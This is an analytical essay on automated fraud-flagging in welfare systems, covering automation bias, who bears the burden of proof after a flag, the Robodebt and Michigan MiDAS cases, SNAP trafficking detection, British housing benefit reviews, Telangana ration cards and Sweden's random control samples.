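In a more recent experiment, people rejected correct advice from an AI system more often than they followed incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with members of the public, and found this pattern in both groups. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. The experiment included cases in which the system gave a wrong answer, but none in which it failed to raise an alarm. In a benefits office, such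 a failure would mean that nobody examines a claim with an error because the model did not flag it.

Even the cadets' low rate would matter in fraud detection. If reviewers in the invented agency described earlier accepted 9 per cent of its 1,600 wrong flags, they would find errors in 144 sound claims. At 3.9 per cent, they would do so in about 62. These figures are illustrations, not predictions, because a military academy is very different from a benefits office. But they show why general scepticism about computers is not enough to protect honest claimants.

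### A trial with real files

To settle the question, an agency would have to give reviewers the same files with different labels. It could begin with a few thousand old claims and ask an independent panel to decide, without seeing any flags, which were sound. It would then remove the original flags and randomly label each file as selected by the computer, selected by a colleague, or chosen for a random check. Every reviewer should get files with all three labels, so that one unusually harsh reviewer does not distort the result.

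The main measure is how often reviewers find an error in a sound claim. If this rate is the same under all three labels, the flag has not affected their judgement. If the computer's label and the colleague's label both raise it, reviewers are influenced by suspicion from either source. If only the computer's label raises it, reviewers have automation bias.

The trial need not be very large. Suppose reviewers wrongly find an error in 2 per cent of sound claims when they believe the check is random, and in 5 per cent when they believe the computer selected the claim. An agency would need about 590 sound claims under each label to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. Dienst Toeslagen examined about as many files in each group in 2024.

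A flag may do most of its harm by leading reviewers to ask for more documents, and old files can't show how many they would have asked for without it. So the agency would also need to run the trial on new claims, showing reviewers the reason for the review in some cases and hiding it in others. It would record what they asked for, how many reminders they sent and what they decided. To protect claimants, another official who hadn't seen the label could check each benefit reduction before it took effect.

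Van Baaren and van der Heijden's point about the mix of claims suggests another variation, in which some reviewers get a pile where one claim in five contains an error and others get a pile where three in five do. If the second group treated the same sound claims more harshly, hiding the flags would not be enough, and the agency would also have to mix many more ordinary claims into the pile.

The Dutch office had an opportunity to try this in December 2024, when it was running a second pilot of a new model that selects rent benefit claims for review. The pilot was meant to test whether the model worked before regular use. The ministry's analysis had already recommended random samples and control groups for any such model.

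## Who has to prove what after a flag?

A reviewer can judge a flagged claim on its merits only if there is enough evidence, and often there is little. The claimant may have moved house and never seen the letter, or the employer who could have supplied payslips may have closed. Somebody still has to decide what happens to the money, and that decision depends on the burden of proof, the rule about who loses when the facts stay unknown.

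The burden of proof consists of a duty to produce evidence, such as a bank statement, and the risk of losing if the evidence is missing or unclear. Claimants have always had much of the duty to produce evidence, which is how agencies answer Alston's complaint. But when a lender sues over an unpaid loan, the lender normally bears the risk of losing if nobody can show that the borrower took the money. A benefits agency that demands repayment resembles the lender, so one would expect it to have to show that it overpaid, but under a reversed burden of proof the claimant has to show that it didn't.

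An agency can shift the burden of proof to the person flagged without changing any law, by setting a default outcome for when no reply comes. HMRC ended child benefit for parents who did not reply, and the Dutch benefits office could demand back a year's childcare benefit over one missing document. Agencies in Australia and Michigan programmed the default into software, so a flag followed by a few weeks without a reply could lead to a debt or a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case.

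### What silence proves

Defenders of such a default usually argue that honest people answer letters. Whether they are right depends on how many honest people receive the letters and how hard it is for them to reply.

Suppose an agency flags 100 claims, of which 20 contain an overpayment. It writes to all 100 people, but many of the addresses are old and the form is difficult. Of the 20 people who were overpaid, 14 (70 per cent) do not reply, and of the other 80, 48 (60 per cent) do not reply. If the agency sends a debt notice to everyone who did not reply, 77 per cent of the debts are false.

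If the letter reaches everybody and people can reply with a short phone call, perhaps only 5 per cent of the honest people stay silent. The silent group then has 14 overpaid people and 4 others, and 78 per cent of the debts are right. So silence can be evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends largely on the agency's letters and forms.

### A year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits through a service called Centrelink. (All sums in the Australian case are in Australian dollars.) DHS had long compared the income claimants declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. This data matching flagged about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the roughly 20,000 that looked riskiest, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Richard Glenn was then the acting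 Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government.

Under the old procedure, a compliance officer sent the claimant a legal notice asking for payslips. If that failed, the officer used the department's legal powers to get fortnightly pay records from the employer. Guidelines allowed officers to spread an annual figure over the year only after they had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income. The guidelines also warned that the result might be wrong for someone who had worked part of the year or whose pay varied.

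In 2015 the department dropped most of this work under the scheme that Australians came to call Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the overview of a later report by a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers. According to the overview, the department planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three past tax years. It would treat the tax office's figures as the main evidence of earnings and could act on them without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. The commission wrote that the department had placed the "onus" on recipients to contradict the figures.

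DHS processed the first 100,000 or so cases by hand from July 2015, and fully launched an online system in September 2016. The system sent each person a letter with the employer's figures and gave them 21 days to confirm or correct these online. If they did not respond after a reminder, it spread their pay evenly over the period of employment that the employer had reported, calculated a debt and sent a demand. It often added a 10 per cent "recovery fee". *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on officials' conduct in the affair, describes the letter as inviting the recipient "to rebut the inference" that they had under-reported their income.

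The inference was unsound because Australian income support depends on what a person earned in each fortnight, while the tax office generally held one figure for the whole year.

Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight. The first $100 a recipient earns each fortnight doesn't reduce the benefit, and every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A woman works in a shop from July to December and earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. The shop has no more work for her, so she claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly declares no earnings. She receives 13 × $500 = $6,500 and is entitled to all of it.

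If the shop has told the tax office that she worked there all year, the program divides her $26,000 by 26 and assumes that she earned $1,000 every fortnight. Her benefit should then have been:

$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

The program therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in all. The fee raises the demand to $6,435, although she owes nothing.

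Suppose instead that she had earned the whole $26,000 during the 13 fortnights when she was on the benefit, and had hidden it. She would have been entitled to nothing and would owe the full $6,500. But her annual pay would be the same, so the program would again calculate a debt of $5,850. An annual figure can't be used to tell whether a claimant declared all of her income or none of it.

In 2017, Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, warned about income averaging. He recalled in the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

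### A letter that was not a debt notice

DHS maintained that its first letter only asked people to check their details, and from February 2017 it wrote in the letter that it was not a debt letter. This was accurate, as the letter demanded no money, but it was also a version of the flag-only claim. In the original letters, the department had warned people that if they did not go online, it would update their records using their employer's figures. It did not clearly explain that this could produce a debt, or that it would average their pay.

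The letters were also easy to miss and hard to answer. Many went to people who had left the benefit years earlier, either at their last known address or through a government online account they no longer checked. DHS left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters until January 2017, which the royal commission found was a deliberate choice to force people to respond online. The department's website had told claimants to keep payslips for only six months, but the department was now asking about earnings up to five or six years old.

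People who responded could still get a debt based on averaged income. The letter asked them to "confirm" their income, and many did because the annual figure was right. They did not know that DHS would then spread it evenly over the year.

The department could have predicted how often this would happen. In its 2015 pilots, 40 per cent of people made contact after the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax office's annual figures. At those rates, 60 out of 100 people would not make contact and another 20 would accept the annual figures, leaving up to 80 open to averaging. According to the department, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online system by 27 January 2017, or 99,404 recipients, had averaged debts.

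Glenn investigated complaints about these debts for his 2017 report. The table shows six of the cases he described, in which staff later recalculated the debt using better information.

| Person | First demand | After recalculation | Why DHS averaged the person's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms H | $5,874.53 | $0 | She did not answer the first letter, and her employer had reported a full year's work |
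| Ms C | $4,386.09 | $507.55 | She went online but could not work out how to correct the fortnightly figures |
| Mr S | $3,777.43 | $0 | He confirmed the annual figure, which was correct |
| Ms G | $2,914.20 | $610.07 | The letters went to an online account that she had set up for health insurance |
| Ms D | $2,203.24 | $332.21 | She accepted the annual figure online, although she had her payslips |
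| Ms B | $1,441.64 | $267.51 | The letters went to her parents' address |

The demands totaled $20,597, and the recalculated debts $1,717. These people had complained to an ombudsman, so their debts were probably more wrong than most, but their cases still show several ways an honest person could fail to rebut the inference. In the most striking case, DHS had contacted Ms H's employer in December 2010 and confirmed that she had stopped working there that November. Six years later, a debt collector was asking her for money because she could not prove she had stopped.

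Glenn thought it reasonable to ask people about discrepancies but found it unfair to make them collect evidence from several years earlier, since they lacked DHS's powers to demand records. He recommended that DHS use those powers when someone had made a genuine effort to get the records and failed. He also recommended that it explain averaging in its letters, but he did not tell it to stop averaging.

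He was "satisfied" that the debts were accurate, based on the information available to DHS at the time. By this standard, the $5,850 debt in the invented example is also accurate, because the department knew the woman's annual pay but not her fortnightly pay, and the program did the sum correctly. Any debt can meet this standard if the agency collects little enough information.

Glenn also rejected critics' use of the finding that about 20 per cent of people who received a letter had no debt once they explained the discrepancy, which the press called an error rate. He pointed out that the figure counted people whom DHS had asked for an explanation, and that it had been similar under the old manual process, at 17 to 25.5 per cent. He was right that a letter is not a debt, but the figure includes only the wrong flags that recipients managed to correct, and leaves out everyone with a false debt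 who stayed silent. The similar rate under the manual process is not reassuring, because an officer would then have asked the employer if a recipient stayed silent.

The comparison is also doubtful because staff had already investigated the riskiest discrepancies, and Glenn himself noted that the remaining ones might be less likely to turn out to be debts. If so, the share of people cleared should have risen. It may have stayed level because many people whom the old process would have cleared were now getting averaged debts.

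### What officials told the Ombudsman

Glenn did not have an honest account of the scheme's legal basis. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. When the Ombudsman's office pressed for earlier advice in 2017, officials handed over the 2014 advice but claimed that DHS had since changed the process to let recipients correct the tax figures, and that the lawyers' concern therefore no longer applied.

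The royal commission found that this explanation was untrue, because recipients' chance to correct the figures had always been part of the plan. It also thought the explanation made no sense. A chance to reply lets a recipient supply evidence, but if the recipient does not use it, the agency still has only an annual figure.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 on six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. It found that Serena Wilson, who had dealt with the Ombudsman on behalf of the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation. It also found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It referred no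 one for prosecution, partly because key admissions to its investigators would have been inadmissible in a criminal court.

These findings weaken the Ombudsman's report as evidence that the scheme was lawful. They matter less for its account of how the letters and the averaging worked, which came largely from complaints and the department's technical documents.

### Putting an official back

The royal commission found "no meaningful human intervention" when the online system calculated debts and notified people of them, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). In January 2017, a Centrelink whistleblower had complained that staff could not check the system's results against evidence the person or employer had already supplied, according to extracts from the commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

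In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summed up the report's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That is a fair response to cases like Ms H's, where an official who opened the file could have found the answer. Staff reassessments also cut the debts in all six cases above.

But from July 2015, the department had compliance officers handle the scheme's first cases by hand. The officers no longer asked employers for pay records, and when a recipient did not respond, they averaged the annual figure themselves. Recipients who telephoned could speak to an officer who could listen and make judgements, which was a real advantage over the website. Otherwise, the officers issued the same kind of debt that the software later would.

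Automation explains the scale of Robodebt and the poor treatment of people who tried to respond. People who stayed silent were given false debts because of the rule about silence, which staff and software both applied. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* later listed what was different about the online system, starting with a change in how the department found facts and in the quality of information it would accept for a decision.

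### The courts on averaged income

Deanna Amato, represented by Victoria's state legal aid service, brought a test case in the Federal Court. DHS had demanded about $2,900 from her, added a fee and taken her tax refund. During the case it recalculated the debt as $1.48, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

The government conceded in November 2019 that it had acted unlawfully (Victoria Legal Aid, *'I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice'*, 2019). The reason given in the court's orders was that the department had assumed Amato earned her income evenly over 26 fortnights, and there was "no probative material" (nothing tending to prove it) to support this assumption (The Canberra Times, *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*). The court made the orders by consent, so no judge had to choose between competing arguments.

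A document from Amato's case, published by Victoria Legal Aid, shows that DHS already had the earnings she had reported at the time for the relevant fortnights. DHS set aside these reports, the only fortnightly evidence it had, although it could describe its default as a way of coping with missing evidence. It also could have asked her employer to confirm her earnings but did not.

A class action followed on behalf of about 648,000 people. According to the summary of the judgment in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each. It had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, so nearly nine in ten had repaid something, or had money taken from them, towards debts with no proper legal basis. An agency should therefore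 be wary of counting repayments as a sign that its flags were right.

The government had already promised to refund the money and cancel the debts. It then also agreed to pay $112 million, including legal costs, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021. Justice Murphy called the affair a "massive failure of public administration" but found little evidence to prove that ministers and senior officials had known the system was unlawful. The royal commission later revealed more about what officials knew. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million to settle the continuing litigation.

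The judgment also shows a limit to the legal objection. About 202,000 people in the class action had debts that DHS had worked out from their own payslips, bank statements or other information, and they got no share of the $112 million. Their lawyers would have had to argue that the debts were tainted because people had supplied the documents in response to letters from an unlawful system. Justice Murphy thought that claim would probably fail.

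This distinction supports a narrow version of the flag-only claim. Using the flag as a substitute for evidence was illegal, but a debt could stand if a faulty system prompted a check and the check produced good evidence of an overpayment.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a clear route to review, and publication of the business rules so that experts could examine them. It also recommended giving recipients ample opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before recovery started, and reinstating a six-year limit on debt recovery. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

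The commission did not recommend a rule that a recipient's silence cannot prove a debt. Perhaps it saw no need for one because existing law already required a decision about actual fortnightly income, but that law did not prevent four years of averaging. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

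### Michigan's questionnaires

In Michigan, claimants who did not respond could be found dishonest as well as in debt. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), drawing on the claimants' allegations.

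When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire with set answers, including a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. Claimants had ten days to respond. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming. If a claimant did not reply, or the program treated the reply as unsatisfactory, MiDAS automatically issued a finding of fraud. It also spread earnings evenly over a three-month period, so someone who had worked for the first half and then claimed benefits could appear to have hidden wages.

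The state could demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value. Someone who had received $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

Pay records can show that someone was overpaid, but proving fraud also requires evidence that they knew what they told the agency was false. Failing to answer a questionnaire two years later is very poor evidence of what they knew when they filled in the form.

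The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone in 2015 and then rechecked those it had made since the launch. It finished the review in 2017.

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases rechecked | Findings that proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | About 40,200 | 85% |
| Some involvement of staff | About 22,600 | 44% |

In total, roughly 44,000 of 62,800 findings were wrong, or 70 per cent. The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, which supports the view that having a person in the process helps. However, the cases that reached staff may have differed from the others. For instance, claimants who replied may have been more likely to get an official's attention. Even with staff involved, 44 per cent of fraud findings were wrong, so their involvement was a poor safeguard.

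These error rates also depend on the burden of proof. A reviewer who requires evidence of intent will overturn a finding based only on the claimant's silence, even if the claimant did lie. Some of the 44,000 may have been dishonest, and others may have owed money without being dishonest. The review shows that the agency lacked grounds for calling these people fraudsters, but it doesn't show that all of them were innocent.

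The state's Auditor General separately criticised the agency's customer service in 2016, including its unanswered calls. This affects how much a failure to reply proves, because someone who called and could not get through looks the same in the agency's records as someone who ignored the letter.

The claimants mainly argued in court that the state had taken their property without due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing. In *Cahoo*, the Sixth Circuit let this claim go ahead. The case was at an early stage, so the judges assumed the allegations were true and did not decide whether they were.

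Other claimants sued under the state constitution. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the time limit for suing started when the state took someone's money, not when it sent the fraud notice. That helped people who had never seen a notice. In 2022 the court held that the claimants could claim damages from the state, and the two sides settled for $20 million that October.

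### Shops that accept food assistance

The strongest case for putting the burden of proof on a flagged party comes from another American programme, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps. SNAP gives people on low incomes a payment card for buying food at authorised shops. Some shops give customers cash for their benefits and keep a share, an offence known as trafficking.

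The Department of Agriculture looks for trafficking with a system called ALERT, which searches card transactions for suspicious patterns. It might flag a small shop for unusually large purchases, several payments from one household within a short time, or many totals ending in the same number of cents. Officials then examine the shop, often sending someone to look at its stock and comparing its sales with those of similar shops. If they still suspect trafficking, they send the owner a list of the transactions and allow ten days for a reply. Federal law allows officials to rely on transaction data as evidence, and the normal penalty is a permanent ban from the programme, even for a first offence.

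An owner can ask a federal court to overturn the ban. In *Irobe v. USDA* (2018), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, joined several other appeals courts in holding that the owner must then prove that the trafficking probably did not happen. The court relied on the ordinary rule that a person who brings a lawsuit has to prove their case. It upheld the ban without a trial because the owner's explanations did not adequately account for the pattern.

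There are also practical reasons for the rule. A shop chooses to join the programme and can be expected to keep business records, including invoices that show whether it bought enough stock to make the sales it recorded. Trafficking leaves no receipt, and neither the shop nor the customer has a reason to report it. If officials had to catch every shop in an undercover operation, many would keep trafficking.

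The data is also better evidence than Robodebt's. A payment of $150 at 10:05 and another of $140 at 10:09 took place, and only the reason for them is in dispute. Under Robodebt, a person might never have earned the averaged amount that DHS assigned to a particular fortnight.

The objection is that an honest owner has to prove a negative. An innocent shop can produce strange patterns if it sells meat in bulk, lets regular customers buy on credit, or serves relatives who shop together. A card record contains the total but not the items, and a small shop may have no till that records them. Some federal courts have required owners to answer every listed transaction, because one instance of trafficking is enough for a ban. An honest owner with a 99 per cent chance of explaining any one purchase would have about a 13 per cent chance of explaining all 200 on a list.

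The ordinary rule that whoever sues must prove their case is also a weaker argument than it first appears. The owner has to sue only because the government can impose the ban before any court has considered it. If officials had to ask a judge to ban a shop, the same rule would put the burden on them.

SNAP protects households much more than it protects the shops that sell them food. When a state agency accuses a household of deliberately breaking the rules, federal regulations require the agency to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". A shop's better records and its choice to take part are reasonable grounds for some difference, but not for extending the shopkeepers' rule to benefits claimants, who usually have neither.

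### Deciding what silence should mean

The Australian cases suggest a workable rule that an agency should have evidence about the period in question before it claims a debt. Fortnightly payroll records would meet that test, but an annual average would not. The recipient could still have to produce documents that only they hold. If the agency can get the records from an employer or another department, it would have to ask for them before drawing a conclusion from the recipient's failure to respond. A finding of fraud would need separate evidence of what the person knew.

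An agency's best objection is cost. DHS could afford only about 20,000 investigations a year under the old process, and a rule like this might let people escape a debt by ignoring the letters. But they would escape only if the employer's records were also unavailable. The average debt in the department's 2015 pilot was $2,546, enough to pay for several hours of an officer's time, although many of those debts came from averaging and may have been too high. A debt too small to justify a request to an employer may not be worth claiming.

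An agency could estimate how many default decisions are wrong by taking a random sample of people who did not reply, like the one proposed earlier for suspended payments. It would obtain their payroll and bank records under its own powers and work out what each person had actually owed. It should separately count people whose records it cannot find, without treating the decisions about them as right or wrong. For ALERT, the equivalent would be undercover visits to random samples of flagged shops and similar unflagged ones. A shop could pass one visit and still be breaking the rules, but a large difference between the groups would show that the flags help identify shops that do.

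Even with a reliable error rate, someone still has to judge how bad each kind of mistake is. Someone who thinks that one false debt is as bad as missing *k* real ones of the same size should accept a default only if more than *k*/(*k* + 1) of its debts are real. This threshold is half when *k* = 1 and 80 per cent when *k* = 4. In the earlier example with good letters and easy replies, 78 per cent of the default debts were real, so a person who chose *k* = 1 would accept the default and a person who chose *k* = 4 would reject it. Both would reject the version with old addresses and a difficult form, in which 23 per cent of the debts were real.

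Glenn suggested a similar test in April 2017. He asked DHS to check a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had not replied, and to reconsider who should bear the risk when information was incomplete. DHS had told him that it had never modelled how many debts were likely to be too high. It continued to average incomes until November 2019.

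## Are wrong flags found and corrected?

DHS could claim debts for four years without knowing how many were false, because the routine work of a flagging system produces little evidence of its mistakes. Staff examine the claims that the software flags, record what they find and move on. To learn how often the software or the staff were wrong, someone has to check claims that weren't flagged or review closed decisions.

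### How mistakes stay out of sight

The invented agency described earlier, with 5,000 errors among its 100,000 claims, finds 400 of them by checking 2,000 flagged claims. Its managers cannot see the other 4,600, because their 20 per cent hit rate covers only the flagged claims.

A random control sample fills this gap. If the agency also checks 1,000 randomly chosen claims in the same way, reviewers should find about 50 errors. Managers can then estimate that the whole caseload contains about 5,000 errors (roughly 3,650 to 6,350, allowing for chance) and that the model finds about one in twelve of them.

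One-sided checking also distorts what the next model learns. Suppose half the agency's claimants are tenants and half are homeowners, and errors are equally common in both groups. For some forgotten reason, the agency has been checking 1,500 tenants and 500 homeowners. If one check in five finds an error in either group, reviewers will record 300 errors among tenants and 100 among homeowners. If a developer then trains a new model on the whole caseload and treats every unchecked claim as correct, the model will rate tenants as three times as risky. It will direct three-quarters of the checks at tenants, reviewers will again find three times as many errors among them, and the next version will learn the same thing. This happens even though every recorded error is real, and even if no reviewer is prejudiced. The random sample would expose the mistake, because it would contain about 500 people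 from each group and about 25 errors in each.

Training only on checked claims avoids that problem, because in both groups one check in five finds an error. But the model then learns little about people the agency rarely checks, such as the under-27s in Rotterdam.

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) blames a loop of this kind for part of the Dutch scandal. Amnesty describes a model that learned from experience without meaningful human oversight, and so kept flagging people without Dutch nationality more often. This may well have happened, but the model also used nationality directly, which would have produced the same pattern without learning.

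Strict reviewers are harder to detect. In the earlier example, they wrongly found errors in 80 of 1,600 sound claims. If they are equally strict with the random sample, they will record about 98 errors there, 50 real and 48 false. Specialists who recheck the findings will reject one in six of those from flagged claims but about half of those from the random sample, because real errors are rarer in the random sample. This comparison works only if reviewers cannot tell which claims were chosen at random. If they are less strict with those claims and find only the 50 real errors, the model will seem almost five times as good as chance when it is four times as good.

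Appeals reveal few of these errors. If one in ten of those 80 people appeals and wins, the agency reverses 8 of its 480 adverse decisions, fewer than 2 per cent, and can present this as proof of its accuracy. The real error rate is 17 per cent, and an independent recheck of 100 randomly chosen decisions would probably give a similar figure. In the Netherlands, claimants objected to about 6 per cent of the reductions that followed selection by the model.

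### Housing benefit reviews in Britain

British councils pay housing benefit, which helps tenants on low incomes with their rent. To help councils find errors, DWP sends them risk scores from a model that estimates the chance that a claimant's circumstances have changed. In a 2019 pilot, 16 councils reviewed claims that the model had ranked as high or medium risk. According to DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch* (2020), the reviews changed the benefit in 64 per cent of high-risk cases and 22 per cent of medium-risk ones. DWP judged the model a good predictor, offered councils £21.43 a review and planned up to 200,000 reviews over half a year.

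The national results were much worse. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) uses three years of figures that the group obtained from DWP, which show that only about one review in three found that the claimant was receiving the wrong amount. The group put the cost of the fruitless reviews at £4.4 million and wrote that hundreds of thousands of innocent people went through them "every year". But £4.4 million pays for about 205,000 reviews at £21.43 each, so the 200,000 in the headline seems to be the total for all three years.

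Some of the fall in the hit rate may have come from councils reviewing lower-ranked claims. If about a quarter of the reviewed claims had resembled the pilot's high-risk cases and the rest its medium-risk ones, the hit rate would have been about a third (0.26 × 64 + 0.74 × 22 ≈ 33). DWP also kept claims in the monthly ranking after a council had reviewed them, and left councils to notice the repeats.

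A hit rate of one in three is respectable for a search tool if it is better than chance. The pilot could not show whether it was, because it compared high-risk claims with medium-risk ones, not with claims picked at random. DWP's fraud and error statistics rest on a representative sample of claims, as its *Background information and methodology note* explains. Comparing the hit rate with the share of housing benefit claims in that sample that needed a change, counted in the same way as in the reviews, would show how much the score improves on random selection.

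The one in three reviews counted as successful may include some where the claimant never replied but was entitled to the full amount. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative*, a set of answers to councils' questions, lets councils count a review as successful if the claimant does not send the requested information and the council then ends the claim. The council records the result as a decrease in benefit. There are four outcome codes, for an increase, a decrease, no change and an unknown result, but none for a decision that the council later reverses.

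DWP also measures each council's performance with a ratio:

accuracy indicator = value of the reductions the council made ÷ value of the reductions DWP's model expected

Ending a claim counts as a reduction of the full amount. Increases do not count, because DWP estimates that unidentified reductions are far larger and thinks a combined measure would be complicated. Wrongly stopping a claim worth £150 a week therefore improves a council's indicator as much as catching a £150 error.

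DWP treats non-response more carefully in its national statistics. If a claimant in the sample does not supply evidence and the claim ends, DWP assumes fraud, but its staff look at the case again after four months in case new evidence has arrived.

One council took three years to correct a mistake of this kind. In 2021 it ended the housing benefit of a single mother of three who had not sent proof of her income and more than a year of Universal Credit calculations. She fell more than £20,000 behind with her rent, and the council threatened to evict her (The Independent, *Council threatens to evict woman after wrongly axing housing benefit*). Her lawyer argued that the council had no good reason to ask for the papers, because people on Universal Credit automatically qualify for full housing benefit and she had already shown that she was on it. According to Cornerstone Barristers' *Local authority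 agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit* (2024), the council conceded after receiving a draft of the legal challenge, and paid her more than £19,000. The chambers only suspect that DWP's score prompted the review. If it did, the guidance allowed the council to record an unlawful decision as a successful outcome.

The scheme now concentrates on pensioners. Lewes and Eastbourne Councils' *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* reports that DWP asked for a review of every pension-age claim in 2025-26 unless the claimant also received Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners. Checking every claim in a category puts more people with correct claims through a review, but it leaves none of the category's errors in unreviewed claims. If DWP still scores these claims, it could count how many errors a score-based selection would have missed.

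### Cancelled ration cards in Telangana

Officials in the Indian state of Telangana cancelled ration cards, which entitle poor households to subsidised food, and checked the cases afterwards. To look for households that should not have a card, the state uses Samagra Vedika, a system that links government databases into one profile of each resident. From 2016 the state cancelled about 1.9 million cards. The News Minute's *Should be cautious* reports that the system took 17 parameters into account.

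The activist S.Q. Masood went to court because the state had given cardholders no hearing. Telangana's High Court dismissed the case on the ground that the government had lifted the pandemic lockdown. On 27 April 2022 the Supreme Court of India, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), ordered the state to carry out field verification of all the cancelled cards. It also told the state's most senior civil servant to explain what field checks, if any, officials had made before cancelling the cards. Rechecking began, covering 163,000 cards in the city of Hyderabad alone, according to The Siasat Daily's *Cancelled ration cards from 2016 to be reverified*.

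The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* reports that the state wrongly denied food to over 15,000 people. The error rate depends on how many of the 1.9 million cancelled cards officials rechecked. If each mistake concerned one card, the rate would be below 1 per cent if they rechecked them all, but 7.5 per cent if they rechecked 200,000. At the higher rate, the state would have wrongly cut off more than 140,000 households in total. Some of the cards may also have belonged to people who had died or moved away, since the 1.9 million covers every cancellation under a central government directive.

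Officials did not always correct a mistake after finding it. Bismillah Bee, a poor widow, has waited more than seven years for her rations. The Reporters' Collective found that officials accepted the system was wrong about her, then gave another reason for refusing. The state also boasts of how much subsidy Samagra Vedika has saved, and each wrongly cancelled card adds to the total.

The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that in January 2024 the state was using the same technology to issue new cards. Mistakes at that stage are harder to trace because a household that never received a card does not appear on any list of cancellations that a court could order officials to verify.

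### Sweden's random sample

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency checked a random control sample, and outsiders used it to find a problem that the hit rate did not show. The agency's model scored people who claimed a benefit for parents staying at home with a sick child and automatically referred those with the highest scores for investigation. In 2018 the ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency, concluded that the model did not treat people equally. According to Amnesty International USA, the agency replied that the analysis was flawed.

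Journalists later asked the agency for the data, but it refused for three years, so they obtained it from the inspectorate. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes their analysis. The data covers 6,129 people the agency investigated in 2017, 5,082 selected by the model and 1,047 selected at random. In the table, a value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

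| Group | Compared with | Chance of selection | Chance of selection for people who had made no mistake | Chance that a flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background | Swedish background | Almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree | University degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below the median | Income above the median | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

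The last column alone suggests that the model treated women and men almost alike. The random sample suggests it did not, because women in it had made no more mistakes than men. An invented example shows how both can be true. Out of 10,000 men and 10,000 women, one in five of each group makes a mistake. A model flags 40 men and 60 women, and half the flags in each group are right. The hit rates are identical, but investigators wrongly investigate 30 of the 8,000 women with correct applications and only 20 of the 8,000 such men.

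The Swedish sample of about 460 men and 590 women was large enough for this purpose. If a fifth of applications contained a mistake, chance could produce a gap between the sexes of about five percentage points. Selecting women 1.5 times as often would have been justified only if around 24 per cent of women's applications and 16 per cent of men's contained mistakes, a gap of eight points.

The agency has a better case on foreign background. Flags on people with a foreign background were right more often than flags on others, so selecting more of them is justified if the only goal is a high hit rate. But someone with a foreign background and a correct application was 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation.

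After the inspectorate's report, the agency designed a fairness test. A group fails the first step if its share of the model's selections is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44 per cent of the random sample, so the model could cut their share to just over 22 per cent, selecting about 3.5 women for every man, and still pass. Groups that fail go to a second step, which compares their share of the flags with their share of the correct flags. Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the test. Only the university-educated failed the first step, because their share had halved, but they passed the second, so the model would have gone into use unchanged.

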